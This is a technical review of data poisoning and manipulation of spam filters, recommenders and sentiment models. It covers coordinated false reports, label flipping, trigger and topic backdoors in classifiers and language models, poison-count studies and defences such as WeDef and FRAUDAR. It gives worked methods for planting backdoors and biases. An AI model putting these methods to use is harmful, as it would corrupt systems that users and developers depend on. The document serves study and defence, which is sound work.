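Mail services let users report unwanted messages as spam and mark wrongly blocked ones as "not spam". Training on these reports can help a filter correct its mistakes, but it also exposes the filter to false reports. Bursztein described spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to shift the boundary between what the filter blocked and what it let through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded.

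Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, 100 reports from one account have a total weight of about 5.2. But 100 accounts that each send one report still have a total weight of 100, so the rule does little against coordination.

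Bursztein also recommends two checks before a retrained filter goes into use. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same mail to see how much their results differ, and test the new one on a fixed collection of known attacks and ordinary messages. These checks can reveal a harmful change even if the operator has not identified the accounts behind it.

### Coordinated use of "Not Interested"

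Many platforms have a "Not Interested" button for unwanted recommendations. It is separate from reporting a post for breaking the rules, which can lead to the post's removal. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposed a recommender that uses "Not Interested" feedback to keep the share of unwanted items below a chosen limit, $\alpha$.

The system predicts the probability $r(i,u)$ that user $u$ will flag item $i$ as unwanted. It removes the item if $1 - r(i,u)$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, so raising the threshold removes more items. It replaces removed items with ones the user has already watched and did not flag.

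Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold. The system sets aside data from $Q$ users, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold, it computes $\hat R(\lambda)$, the average share of these users' recommendations that they flagged. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{Q}{Q+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{Q+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term covers the case where the next user flags everything. If new users come from the same population as the calibration set, the expected share of unwanted items in their recommendations is at most $\alpha$, even if the predictions $r(i,u)$ are poor. The guarantee holds on average across users, so some may still see more unwanted items than the limit.

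The weakness is that everyone shares one threshold. In their 2026 study, De Toni and colleagues assume that $K$ of the users in the calibration set coordinate, and that they flag a share $r^{adv}$ of their recommendations on average. The expected share of unwanted items for ordinary users is then at most

$$\max\left\{0,\ \alpha - \frac{K}{Q+1}\, r^{adv}\right\}$$

The attack therefore makes the guarantee stricter. Ordinary users see fewer unwanted items, but they also lose many items they would have liked.

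For example, suppose ordinary users flag 0.2% of their recommendations, and the platform wants to reduce this by a quarter, to 0.15%. The calibration set has 4,000 users, and 40 attackers among them flag 10% of the recommendations that remain after filtering. The attackers use up about 0.1 percentage points of the limit, which leaves about 0.05 points for everyone else. The system therefore has to cut unwanted recommendations by about three quarters instead of one quarter.

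A small group can have this much influence because most people rarely flag anything. The 2025 paper examined a month of activity by 7,601 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, all of whom had given negative feedback at least once. About 60% of them flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100.

The most effective attackers flag videos with the lowest predicted risk, since these remain in the recommendations until the threshold is very high. These attackers need access to the platform's hidden risk scores. De Toni and colleagues also tested attackers who flagged the most-liked videos, the highest-ranked videos, a particular category or a random selection.

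They used the Kuaishou data to simulate the attacks, with groups of up to 1% of the calibration users, or about 40 people. One measure of damage was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant videos are nearer the top of the list. Forty attackers who flagged at most 1% of what they saw reduced nDCG for other users by up to 20%.

A group of about eight attackers, each flagging 10% of videos, reduced nDCG by about 10% if they knew the risk scores and by about 2% if they flagged the most-liked videos. Recall, the share of relevant videos that reached the top 20, fell by about 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. These changes are plain differences between scores, so a 10% reduction appears to mean a drop of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Much of the damage came from recommending videos that users had already seen. These made up to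 80% of other users' recommendations when 40 attackers flagged 10% of videos and knew the risk scores.

Attackers without the hidden scores caused little measurable loss when they flagged less than 1% of videos. All the strategies caused noticeable damage at 10%, but someone who flags that many videos stands out on a platform where few people flag even 1%.

The attackers also failed to suppress a chosen category. When they flagged only videos in that category, its exposure fell no more than when they flagged the same number of videos at random, because the calibration counts flags regardless of which videos received them. This result may depend on the set-up, since the simulation recalculated the threshold but did not retrain the recommender or its risk predictions. A platform that retrained on the flags might learn to predict a higher risk for the targeted videos, which could reduce that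 category's exposure selectively.

A few people who press the button often and sincerely could also do this kind of damage by raising the threshold for everyone. Some users press it because they are tired of repetition, but this system responds to flags by showing more videos that people have already seen, so their complaints could make the repetition worse.

De Toni and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each user, based only on that user's own flags, so a coordinated group would affect only its own recommendations. Under the strongest attack, personal thresholds improved nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4 compared with a shared threshold, and nearly eliminated the repeated videos. The system had to replace only about 1.5 videos in each list of 20.

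Personal thresholds need enough data about each user. The calibration formula still includes the term $1/(Q+1)$, where $Q$ is now the number of that user's past interactions. A limit of 0.15% therefore requires at least 666 interactions, even from a user who has never flagged anything. The median user in the Kuaishou data watched 4,623 videos in a month, so regular users would soon qualify. De Toni and colleagues suggest giving newcomers a preset threshold or borrowing one from users with similar behaviour. Borrowing a threshold could let a coordinated group influence newcomers' thresholds by imitating their behaviour.

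## How sentiment models are poisoned

Large numbers of fake posts can distort a sentiment score even if the model labels every post correctly, much as fake votes distort a ranking. If someone adds 200 fake negative posts to 600 positive and 400 negative ones, the share of positive posts falls from 60% to 50%. A more accurate model would not help, so the analyst has to identify the fake posts or limit their weight when combining the labels. The distortion ends when the fake posts fall outside the period that the score covers.

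Poisoning a sentiment model's training data does more lasting damage than distorting its current score with fake reviews, because the model then misclassifies genuine posts until its developers retrain it on clean data. One batch of fake reviews can distort this month's score and then enter the training data for the next version of the model.

### How fake reviews change a word's weight

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in positive and negative reviews. If the training data has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, the weight is roughly

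$$w = \ln\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative reviews that contain the word. Suppose a brand name appears in 40 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. Its weight is ln(40/10) ≈ 1.39, so the name itself counts as a sign of a positive review. If someone adds 60 negative reviews that mention the brand, the weight becomes ln(40/70) ≈ −0.56, and the name counts as a sign of a negative one. In a training set of 10,000 reviews, 60 more barely change the balance between the classes.

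The change matters most for lukewarm reviews. If the weights of the other words in a review add up to +0.5, the model's probability that the review is positive falls from 87% to 49%, so the label changes to negative. An enthusiastic review whose other weights add up to +3 still has a 92% probability of being positive. Common words are much harder to influence. If "film" appears in 4,000 reviews of each kind, adding 60 negative reviews that contain it changes its weight by only about 0.015.

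Label flipping means giving training examples the wrong label, such as marking a positive review as negative. Flipping labels at random is inefficient. If a word appears in 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, and an attacker flips a random 10% of all labels, the counts become 82 and 18. The word's weight, the natural log of the ratio of positive to negative counts, falls from 2.20 to 1.52 but stays positive. Concentrating the flips on texts that mention the target is more effective.

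When developers use star ratings as labels for a sentiment model, anyone with an account can add a mislabelled example to the training data by writing warm praise and giving it one star. Label flipping therefore does not always require direct control over the training labels, although *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that researchers usually assume it does. The assumption is correct when a company's own staff label the texts, because an outsider can then submit a review but cannot choose its label.

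The 60 fake reviews in the brand example don't need false labels. Each can be an ordinary one-star complaint, false only in that no customer had the experience it describes, so checking that the stars match the text would not catch it.

### Trigger sentences

A backdoor affects a model's output only for texts that contain a trigger. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, tested one on IMDb film reviews. Their model was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward. They trained it on 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, and tested it on another 10,000.

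To poison the data, they took between 50 and 500 negative reviews, inserted a sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at a random point in each, and changed the labels to positive. The sentence is unrelated to whether the film was good, but in the poisoned data it almost always appears with a positive label. They then added the same sentence to 300 negative test reviews and counted how many the model labelled as positive. The table shows averages over five runs.

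| Altered reviews | Success, 5-word trigger | Success, 10-word trigger | Success, 15-word trigger | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 84.5% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 83.6–84.0% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% | 84.0–84.4% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 84.0–84.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 84.1–84.3% |

Longer triggers worked better when few reviews were altered. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by less than one percentage point in all these cases.

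The success rates include some ordinary mistakes, because even a clean model labels some negative reviews as positive. Dai and Chen do not report how often this happens. *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) measured it with BERT, a more capable language model. After training on clean data, BERT labelled 14–17% of negative IMDb reviews with a trigger as positive. A success rate of 57.5% therefore overstates the backdoor's effect, though a rate above 95% leaves little doubt that the backdoor works.

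Each text that the model is meant to misread must contain the trigger sentence. Spammers can add it because they write their own messages, but a seller who wants customers' complaints to count as praise cannot, because customers will not include it.

### Topics as triggers

An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that other people will use anyway. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) trained models to label positive Yelp reviews as negative if they concerned Asian food or, in another test, a waitress.

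Their method converts each review into a list of numbers, $z$, from which a second network can write a review. To find the direction that represents a topic, they average the lists for all the training reviews that contain a word such as "Asian". They then move a positive review in that direction:

$$z' = \frac{z + \lambda\delta}{\|z + \lambda\delta\|}$$

where $\delta$ is the topic's direction and $\lambda$ sets how far the review moves. The network turns $z'$ back into text, and the attacker labels the result as negative. One review that praised a restaurant's fajitas became "Food is good Thai fare." The trigger is therefore a subject, which different reviews can express in different words.

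BERT and two similar models learned both biases when 1% of the training samples were poisoned, and their accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed close to that of clean models. The effect faded when the poisoned share fell to around 0.2% for Asian food and 0.05% for the waitress. Chan and colleagues suggest that their method captured "waitress" better than "Asian" because 1,522 training reviews contained the first word and only 420 contained the second.

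The result is less convincing because the test reviews came from the same generator as the poisoned ones. People judged only 29% of the generated Asian-food reviews and 61% of the waitress reviews to be natural, compared with 96% of real reviews. The models may have learned to recognise the generator's style as well as the topic, so the success rates might be lower on real customers' reviews.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The training data consists of 10,000 tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative, and the attacker replaces some of them with texts about AI, all labelled negative. In one version, the attacker also publishes a benchmark that includes such texts, which would make up 125 of its 2,500 items at a poisoning rate of 5%. A model that has learned the bias is marked correct on these items, so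 a developer who wants a high score has a reason to keep the poisoned data.

Language models can also express a bias in what they write. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) examines an existing method for planting such a bias. The attacker adds an instruction such as "describe this politician negatively" to questions about the politician and collects a capable model's answers. The attacker then deletes the instruction and trains the target model on the original questions and the slanted answers.

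In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that topic triggers were generally better than fixed words at producing negative bias, and that neither kind produced positive bias easily. This would make it easier to damage a reputation with poisoned data than to improve one. However, the attacker in their study builds the model and can poison as much of the data as they like, which gives them far more power than a reviewer who controls a few hundred texts.

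### Backdoors with correct labels

Careful developers may have staff relabel the training texts, which would undo the label flipping in the attacks on film and restaurant reviews. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned text already has the label that an honest reader would give it. The backdoor is harder to plant this way, because the model can predict a glowing review's positive label from the praise alone and is less likely to rely on the trigger.

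Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, dealt with this by using many weak triggers at once. They looked for ordinary words that already appeared slightly more often in positive texts, and made the imbalance stronger. They measured it with a z-score:

$$z(w) = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f}}$$

Here $f$ is the number of texts that contain the word $w$, $\hat p$ is the share of those texts that are positive, and $p_0$ is the share of all texts that are positive. Suppose half of all texts are positive, and a word appears in 60 positive and 40 negative texts. Its z-score is 2.0. If an attacker adds the word to 40 more positive texts, the score rises to 5.1.

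At each step of the attack, a language model generates words that would fit naturally into each of the positive texts the attacker controls, either as additions or replacements. The program calculates the highest z-score each word could reach, picks the word with the highest, and makes all the edits that introduce it. The program repeats this until no remaining word could become associated with the positive label. In one example, it picked words including "just", "really", "even" and "film".

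To use the backdoor, the attacker fits as many of these words as possible into a negative text. "I don't like this movie" might become "I just really don't like this film", which is still plainly negative.

Gupta and colleagues tested the attack on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews with 6,920 training examples. They altered 1% of the examples, about 69 sentences. BERT then labelled 62.8% of the attacker's negative sentences as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 91.8%, compared with 91.3% for a clean model. They also tested two earlier attacks under the same rule that labels must stay correct. Rewriting sentences in a biblical style succeeded in 17.0% of cases, and rewriting them with an unusual grammatical structure succeeded in 30.9%.

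The 62.8% figure assumes that the attacker can count words in the entire training set. When the attacker could count words only in their own contributions, success fell to 32.3%. Some apparent successes may also be edits that changed the meaning, because human raters gave the method 0.78 for preserving a sentence's original sentiment.

### Whether the number or the share matters

An attacker can easily supply 1% of a small data set. If poisoning a data set of 100 million texts also required 1%, the attacker would have to write a million texts.

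For some backdoors, the share of training data an attacker must poison falls as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

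Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples added. These backdoors did not concern sentiment, but they cite a 2023 study by Wan and others in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the language model T5 treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

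The word-count example suggests why the number of poisoned texts can matter more than their share of the training data. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, no genuine text contains it, so adding more genuine texts gives the model no evidence against the attacker's label. But genuine reviews do mention brand names. If the data grows tenfold, the brand appears in 400 positive and 100 negative genuine reviews, and sixty fake reviews reduce its weight only to ln(400/160) ≈ 0.92. To make the weight negative, an attacker needs more than 300 fakes, compared with more than 30 in the smaller data set. For a name in common use, the effect depends on the attacker's share of the texts that mention it. Neural networks are more complicated than this, and Souly and colleagues did not test such names.

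The required number also varies greatly with what the attacker wants the model to learn:

| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaBackdoor* (2026) | Wrong label for texts of a certain length | 90 | 91% success on average |
| *SilentCall* (2026) | Hidden use of a software tool | Below 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) | Harmful actions by an AI agent | 2,500 or 50,000 | At most 1.4% success |

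In *SilentCall*'s experiments, poisoning failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. Changing a text's label is simpler than controlling an agent, so it probably takes fewer examples.

Which examples the attacker uses can matter as much as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and found that success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used. In one test, the attacker added nine poisoned examples to 900 clean ones to create a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Random sets of nine had an average success rate of 20%, while a set chosen by their search method reached 80%. The search needed about 1,500 trial training runs on a smaller version of the task,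 which an ordinary reviewer could not carry out. Defenders who test with randomly chosen poison can greatly underestimate the risk.

Adding clean data does not reliably prevent poisoning. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data while keeping the same poisoned examples, and the attack's success rate fell to zero under one training procedure but still reached 71% in some runs under a more common one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data made a backdoor stronger. If all the training examples contain the trigger and show the attacker's behaviour, the model cannot learn which feature should produce that behaviour. Clean examples in the same format show that the behaviour does not occur without the trigger, so the model learns to connect the two.

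### Defences for text classifiers

Most defences look for something unusual about the poisoned texts, such as an odd word, a suspicious link between a word and a label, or a label that does not fit the text. Each defence works only against attacks that leave the kind of evidence it looks for.

ONION, a 2021 method, removes odd words from a text. It uses a language model to measure the text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict, then checks how far the perplexity falls when each word is deleted. Deleting a random word such as "truck" from the middle of a film review makes the text much more predictable, so ONION removes the word. BFClass, from the same year, uses a language model to find words that look out of place, then narrows them down to those strongly associated with one label.

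Jin and colleagues compared these methods with their own, WeDef, which relabels the training texts. They poisoned 5% of the data for word and sentence triggers, and 20% for triggers that consist of an unusual grammatical structure. The table shows each attack's success rate on BERT with IMDb reviews. The last row gives the baseline for a model with no backdoor.

| Defence | Word trigger | Sentence trigger | Grammatical trigger |
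|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| ONION | 25.2% | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| BFClass | 16.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| WeDef | 20.3% | 19.7% | 15.1% |
| Training on clean data only | 16.7% | 14.1% | 16.4% |

ONION and BFClass worked well against single-word triggers but gave almost no protection against fluent sentences, in which no individual word is out of place. ONION can also delete harmless words, and it reduced accuracy on SST-2 from about 91% to 84%. Neither is an obvious defence against the attack in *MetaBackdoor*, because the trigger is the length of the text and there is no word to remove.

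WeDef first builds a classifier without using the suspect labels. Its developers supply only the class names, or a couple of typical words for each class, such as "good" for positive reviews. The classifier labels every training text, and WeDef treats a text as reliable if the new label matches the original.

Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate, there are two classes, and 5% of the texts have flipped labels. For a genuine text, the labels agree when the classifier is right. For a poisoned text, they agree when it is wrong. The share of texts that WeDef keeps is therefore

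$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

and only 0.01/0.77, or 1.3%, of these are poisoned. The drawback is that for every 100 texts, this step sets aside 19 genuine ones to catch four that are poisoned. Many of the 19 are likely to be difficult texts, which a model needs to see in order to learn. WeDef recovers some of them by training an improved classifier on the reliable texts and checking the rest again. It then trains another model to recognise poisoned texts from their wording. In the IMDb tests, the final classifier's accuracy was within about half a percentage point of a model trained on clean data.

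WeDef's results depend on the quality of its starting classifier. The table shows WeDef with a classifier built using class names. With a simpler one built using two typical words per class, the grammatical trigger still succeeded 60% of the time on SST-2.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that WeDef does not work against clean-label attacks, because the labels match the texts. Gupta and colleagues found that other defences also did badly against BITE. With 5% of SST-2 poisoned, BITE succeeded 66.2% of the time with no defence and 60.3% with ONION. CUBE, which looks for texts that the model represents unusually, made no difference. Gupta and colleagues' own defence, DeBITE, removes from the training data every word with a z-score above 3. It reduced BITE's success rate to 56.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

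DeBITE cannot distinguish planted associations from real ones. A word such as "dull" that appears in 40 negative texts and four positive ones has a z-score of 5.4 for the negative label, so DeBITE would delete it too. A lower threshold would remove more planted words but also more of the vocabulary people use to express opinions.

In the brand example, the brand name has a z-score of 4.2 for the positive label before the attack, because real customers like the brand. After 60 fake complaints, its score for the negative label is only about 2.8. DeBITE would therefore delete the name from the clean data but leave it in the poisoned data. WeDef would keep most of the complaints because they are negative texts with negative labels, and ONION would have no odd words to remove. Simple fake reviews can thus get past defences designed for more sophisticated attacks, and finding them requires evidence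 about who wrote them.

Recent work has moved to language models. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's explanations of its labels, and tests this on two 7-billion-parameter models with film reviews and other texts. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) selects a cleaner part of the data to train on. This worked against a rare-word trigger but slightly reduced accuracy on a five-level sentiment task. These tests used inserted words or sentences as triggers, so they are weak evidence about clean-label attacks or fake complaints.

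Das and colleagues tested two ways to remove a bias from a language model. One fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. The other compares the model's output with that of a trusted model and replaces suspicious words. Both reduced the bias, but they either made the model noticeably worse at other tasks or needed much more computation. The second method also requires a trusted model without the same bias, which may be hard to guarantee if both models learned from the same public reviews.

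### Financial and political scores

Investors use sentiment models to turn news and social media posts into trading signals, and a topic backdoor could be especially damaging in these models. If 2% of all posts mention a certain company, misclassifying them changes the share of positive posts across the whole market by at most two percentage points. But a score for that company uses only texts that mention it, so the model could misclassify all of them.

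*Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes how an attacker could alter headlines or earnings reports, or invent press releases, to make trading programs lose money. These attacks manipulate the input to a trained model. Most experiments on financial sentiment test attacks of this kind, so they do not show what would happen if someone poisoned the training data.

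*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports two experiments. In the first, researchers altered a single day's headlines with hidden text and with lookalike letters that have different character codes. FinBERT, a widely used sentiment model for financial text, misread 67% or 99% of the headlines, depending on the method. Simulated annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by 17.70 in the worst case. In the second, researchers wrote fake financial news and revised it based on how a trading agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade.

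*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) found that whether false information succeeds can depend heavily on how it is presented. One type of content never succeeded when it carried an obvious sign of an attack, but succeeded 46% of the time when blended into the news feed. The study also notes that thousands of trading agents may read the same feed and follow similar rules, so one false post could affect many portfolios at once.

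There is little evidence from real markets. In September 2021, a fake press release announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story, according to a Reuters report cited in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026). False text moved the price without anyone having to poison training data, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from sentiment models and how much from people who believed the news.

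Evidence on political sentiment is thinner still. Researchers have poisoned their own models to turn negative when a particular person comes up, and *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes this as one of its four types of attack. But there appears to be no well-documented case in which an outsider's poisoned training data changed a political or financial sentiment score that people relied on. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a fall in a politician's score could reflect a poisoned model, a flood of fake posts or a real change in opinion. To separate these explanations, an analyst could run an older version of the model on the same posts and have people label a random sample by hand. If the old model's scores match the human labels but the new model's do not, the training data is the likely cause. If all three match, the model is probably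 sound, but the posts may still be fake.

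## Finding fake accounts in rating data

A fake complaint can read exactly like an honest one, so a platform often has to judge the account that posted it. Wang and colleagues describe filtering out fake accounts as one of two main kinds of defence for recommenders. A detector can search for odd ratings within one profile, profiles that resemble one another, sudden changes in an item's ratings, or groups of accounts that rate the same items. An attacker can usually hide one of these traces, but doing so tends to require more accounts or weaken the attack.

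### Odd ratings within one profile

Fake profiles usually deviate a lot from the average on the target item and only a little on the rest, as *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) points out. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) turns this into a number:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_i \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{m_i}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of items that account $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by $m_i$ gives more weight to disagreement about items with few ratings, which are easier to promote in some systems. *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) describes RDMA as the earliest feature of its kind, and *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) lists it alongside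 many later ones.

Suppose a fake account rates 19 filler films half a star away from their averages, and each film has 200 ratings. It also gives five stars to a target film with 10 ratings and an average of 2.5. Its rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) is (19 × 0.5/200 + 2.5/10)/20, or about 0.015. An ordinary user who differs from the average by 0.9 stars on 20 films with 200 ratings each has an RDMA of 0.0045, so the fake account stands out.

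The fake account stops standing out if other fake accounts rate the same target highly. If 50 more give the target five stars, its average rises to 4.6 and its number of ratings to 60. The target then adds 0.007 to the first account's sum instead of 0.25, and that account's RDMA falls to about 0.003, lower than the ordinary user's. An honest enthusiast who differs from the average by 0.9 stars on 20 films with only 10 ratings each has an RDMA of 0.09, six times that of the fake account when it acted alone.

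Another common feature is the average similarity between an account and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} w_{u,v}$$

where $w_{u,v}$ is usually the correlation between two accounts' ratings. Average-attack profiles tend to score unusually high and random-attack profiles tend to score low. The warning sign therefore depends on the attack, which is one reason to combine several features.

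A supervised classifier learns from examples how to combine the features. Researchers take a set of real ratings, add simulated fake profiles, compute the features of every account, and train the classifier to separate the two groups. *Re-scale AdaBoost* uses 18 features, including three that measure how often an account gives its filler items the highest, lowest or average rating. AdaBoost builds a series of simple rules, such as "RDMA above 0.01", each time giving more weight to the accounts that earlier rules misclassified. It then classifies each account by a weighted vote of the rules.

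Such classifiers reduce the damage from an attack but don't eliminate it. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), an attacker added fake accounts equal to 5% of users, and a trained detector missed almost 30% of them. The target item's hit ratio still reached 0.67%, about 2.7 times its original level. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) also found that its attack remained effective after a detector excluded the accounts it classified as fake.

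### Profiles that resemble one another

Labelled examples are hard to get, and Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, criticised the detectors of the time for needing many of them and still having low precision. Mehta instead used the structure of the rating table. One version of this approach treats accounts as variables and applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main patterns shared by many variables.

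The method has five steps:

1. Fill in the empty cells of the table, since the calculation cannot handle gaps, and rescale each account's row to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Compute the covariance between every pair of accounts, which measures how far their rows rise and fall together.
3. Find the principal components of this covariance table. The first is the pattern that explains as much of the shared variation as possible, the second explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
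4. Add up the squares of each account's weights in the first few components, $d_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_{k,u}^2$, where $x_{k,u}$ is the weight of account $u$ in component $k$.
5. Sort the accounts by $d_u$ and flag the $r$ accounts with the lowest values.

The flagged accounts contribute least to the main patterns of taste. Real people watch many of the same popular films and broadly agree about which are good, so their ratings vary together. A program that picks filler films at random from the catalogue picks mostly obscure ones, and its ratings of them don't reflect anyone's taste.

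For example, suppose four real accounts correlate at 0.5 with one another, and two fakes correlate at 0.3 with each other and at 0.05 with the real accounts. In the first principal component, each real account has a squared weight of about 0.25 and each fake about 0.007. Many fakes built by the same rule therefore end up together at the bottom of the ranking, even if none looks strange on its own.

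The operator has to guess the size of the attack to choose $r$. If there are 100 fakes and $r$ is 200, at least 100 of the flagged accounts belong to real people, probably those with the least common tastes. An attacker can also pick popular films as fillers, which makes the fake rows vary together with real users' rows. If hundreds of fakes are nearly identical, they can form a strong component of their own and receive high weights in it.

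The detector in *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) looks for that last case directly. It flags an account that is highly correlated with more than a set number of others, on the grounds that attackers work in groups. According to the paper, the correlation threshold must be very high, or the detector will flag genuine users. This method should work less well against Agent4SR, which deliberately varies its fake users.

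### Sudden changes to an item

A detector can start with the items under attack instead of the accounts. Many false ratings within a short time abruptly change an item's average, and *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* uses a Kalman filter to find these jumps. The filter predicts the next value of a changing quantity, compares the prediction with the actual value, and corrects itself. A gap too large to be chance indicates when the attack happened, and the detector can then check the accounts that rated the item at that time.

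Suppose an item receives 20 ratings a week, with an average of 3.0 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1. If an attacker adds 20 fake five-star ratings in one week, that week's average rises to 4.0. Chance alone would rarely move the average of 40 ratings by more than 0.35, so a jump of 1.0 is obvious. If the attacker instead adds one fake rating a week, the weekly average rises by only about 0.1, but adding all 20 takes 20 weeks.

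In matrix factorisation, an item's factor vector, unlike its average rating, depends on the tastes of the people who rated it. A detector can therefore hold the users' factors fixed and compare the item's vector before and after each new batch of ratings.

Suppose there are two factors. Nine science-fiction fans, with factors (1, 0), rate a film one star above their usual level, and three romance fans, with factors (0, 1), rate it one star below. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 1, the film's vector is (0.90, −0.75). Nine more accounts then rate the film one star above their usual level. The table shows the film's average relative to each user's usual level.

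| Who gave the nine new ratings | Film's average | Film's vector | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction fans | 0.50 → 0.71 | (0.95, −0.75) | 0.05 |
| Accounts with the tastes of romance fans | 0.50 → 0.71 | (0.90, 0.46) | 1.21 |

The average rises equally in both cases, but the vector moves about 25 times as far when the ratings come from the unexpected audience. This is a problem for the attacker, because fake accounts need the tastes of the intended audience to influence its recommendations. But an honest change in a film's audience can look the same, for example if romance fans discover the film after its lead actor appears in a popular love story. New items are also hard to check, because every few ratings move their vectors a lot.

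### Dense groups

Sellers of fake reviews want to use each account for many customers. If 50 accounts all review the same 20 products, they leave a block of 1,000 reviews in a table that is otherwise almost empty. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, search for such blocks by treating accounts and products as the nodes of a graph and each review as a link between them. For a group $S$ of accounts and products, the density is

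$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} c_{ij}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of accounts and products together, and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of the review of product $j$ by account $i$. If all weights are 1, the block above has a density of 1,000/70, or about 14. Simply measuring what share of the possible reviews exist would not work, because one account and the one product it reviewed would score 100%.

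FRAUDAR starts with every account and product and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the highest density. When none remain, it returns the densest group it encountered. This is fast, and the result always has at least half the maximum possible density. This guarantee holds because every member of the densest possible group must account for at least $g$, the group's density, in review weights, or removing it would raise the density. When the algorithm first removes a member of that group, everything else still present has at least as much weight attached. Each review counts towards only one account and one product, so the density at that moment is at least half the maximum.

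Fake accounts often add camouflage by also reviewing well-known products. These extra links lie outside the block and leave its density unchanged, as long as the weights do not depend on how many reviews an account writes. Hooi and colleagues therefore base the weights only on the product:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}$$

where $d_j$ is the number of reviews product $j$ has. A review of a product with 50 reviews then counts 2.3 times as much as a review of one with 10,000, so a crowd around a best-seller looks less suspicious. Attackers could dilute the weights by getting honest people to review their customers' products, but that is much harder than adding reviews themselves.

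The guarantee also limits how much fraud can go undetected. If $m_0$ fake accounts serve $n_0$ products, and fakes make up at least a share $\lambda$ of each product's reviews, the number of fake reviews that can escape detection is at most

$$2(m_0 + n_0)\,g^*\,\log(m_0/\lambda + 5)$$

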